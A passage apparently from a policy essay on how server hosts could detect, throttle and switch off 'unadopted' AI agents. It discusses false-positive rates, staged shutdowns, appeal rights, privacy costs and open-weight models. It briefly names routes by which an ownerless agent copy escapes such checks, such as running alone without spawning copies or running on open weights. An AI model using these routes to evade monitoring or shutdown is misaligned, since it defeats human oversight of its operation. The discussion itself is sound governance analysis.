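Mistakes would be common even if everybody acted in good faith. Suppose a host has a million servers running legitimate agents and a thousand running unadopted ones. A test that catches 90% of the unadopted agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 900 unadopted agents and 10,000 legitimate ones. About eleven out of twelve flagged agents would be legitimate, and some might be answering a company's customers or managing somebody's accounts.

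The host could reduce the harm by acting in stages. It could first stop a flagged agent from renting more servers, then ask the account holder to confirm that they want the agent. A legitimate agent would keep working in the meantime, while an unadopted one could not grow through that host. If nobody replied within a day or two, the host could switch the agent off. The host would have to act at once if the agent were attacking other computers.

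A defender of refusal powers can also reply that companies already have them, since they can close accounts under their own terms, often with little explanation. A law could limit refusals to stated reasons and require the company to tell the customer and offer an appeal to someone outside the company. Perez similarly argues that the law should settle who may stop a system and on what evidence, and provide for review when a stop was wrong. These safeguards would slow refusals, so they suit ordinary cases better than emergencies, where the review could come afterwards.

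Privacy is harder to protect, because a company has to examine its customers' requests to look for unadopted agents. Ansari notes that monitoring each use of a model intrudes on people much more than monitoring how a developer trains it. Checking only accounts that run many agents or start new ones would protect most people's privacy, but it would miss an unadopted copy that ran alone and started no others.

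Open-weight models offer some protection against concentrated control, because a person whom every company refuses can still run an agent at home. An unadopted copy can get around the companies' refusal in the same way. A government could prevent that only by restricting the release of weights, which would make everyone more dependent on the few companies the objection is about. For agents on rented servers, it could instead require hosts to refuse unadopted copies. Hosts are more numerous than the developers of leading models and can switch off a server whichever model it runs.
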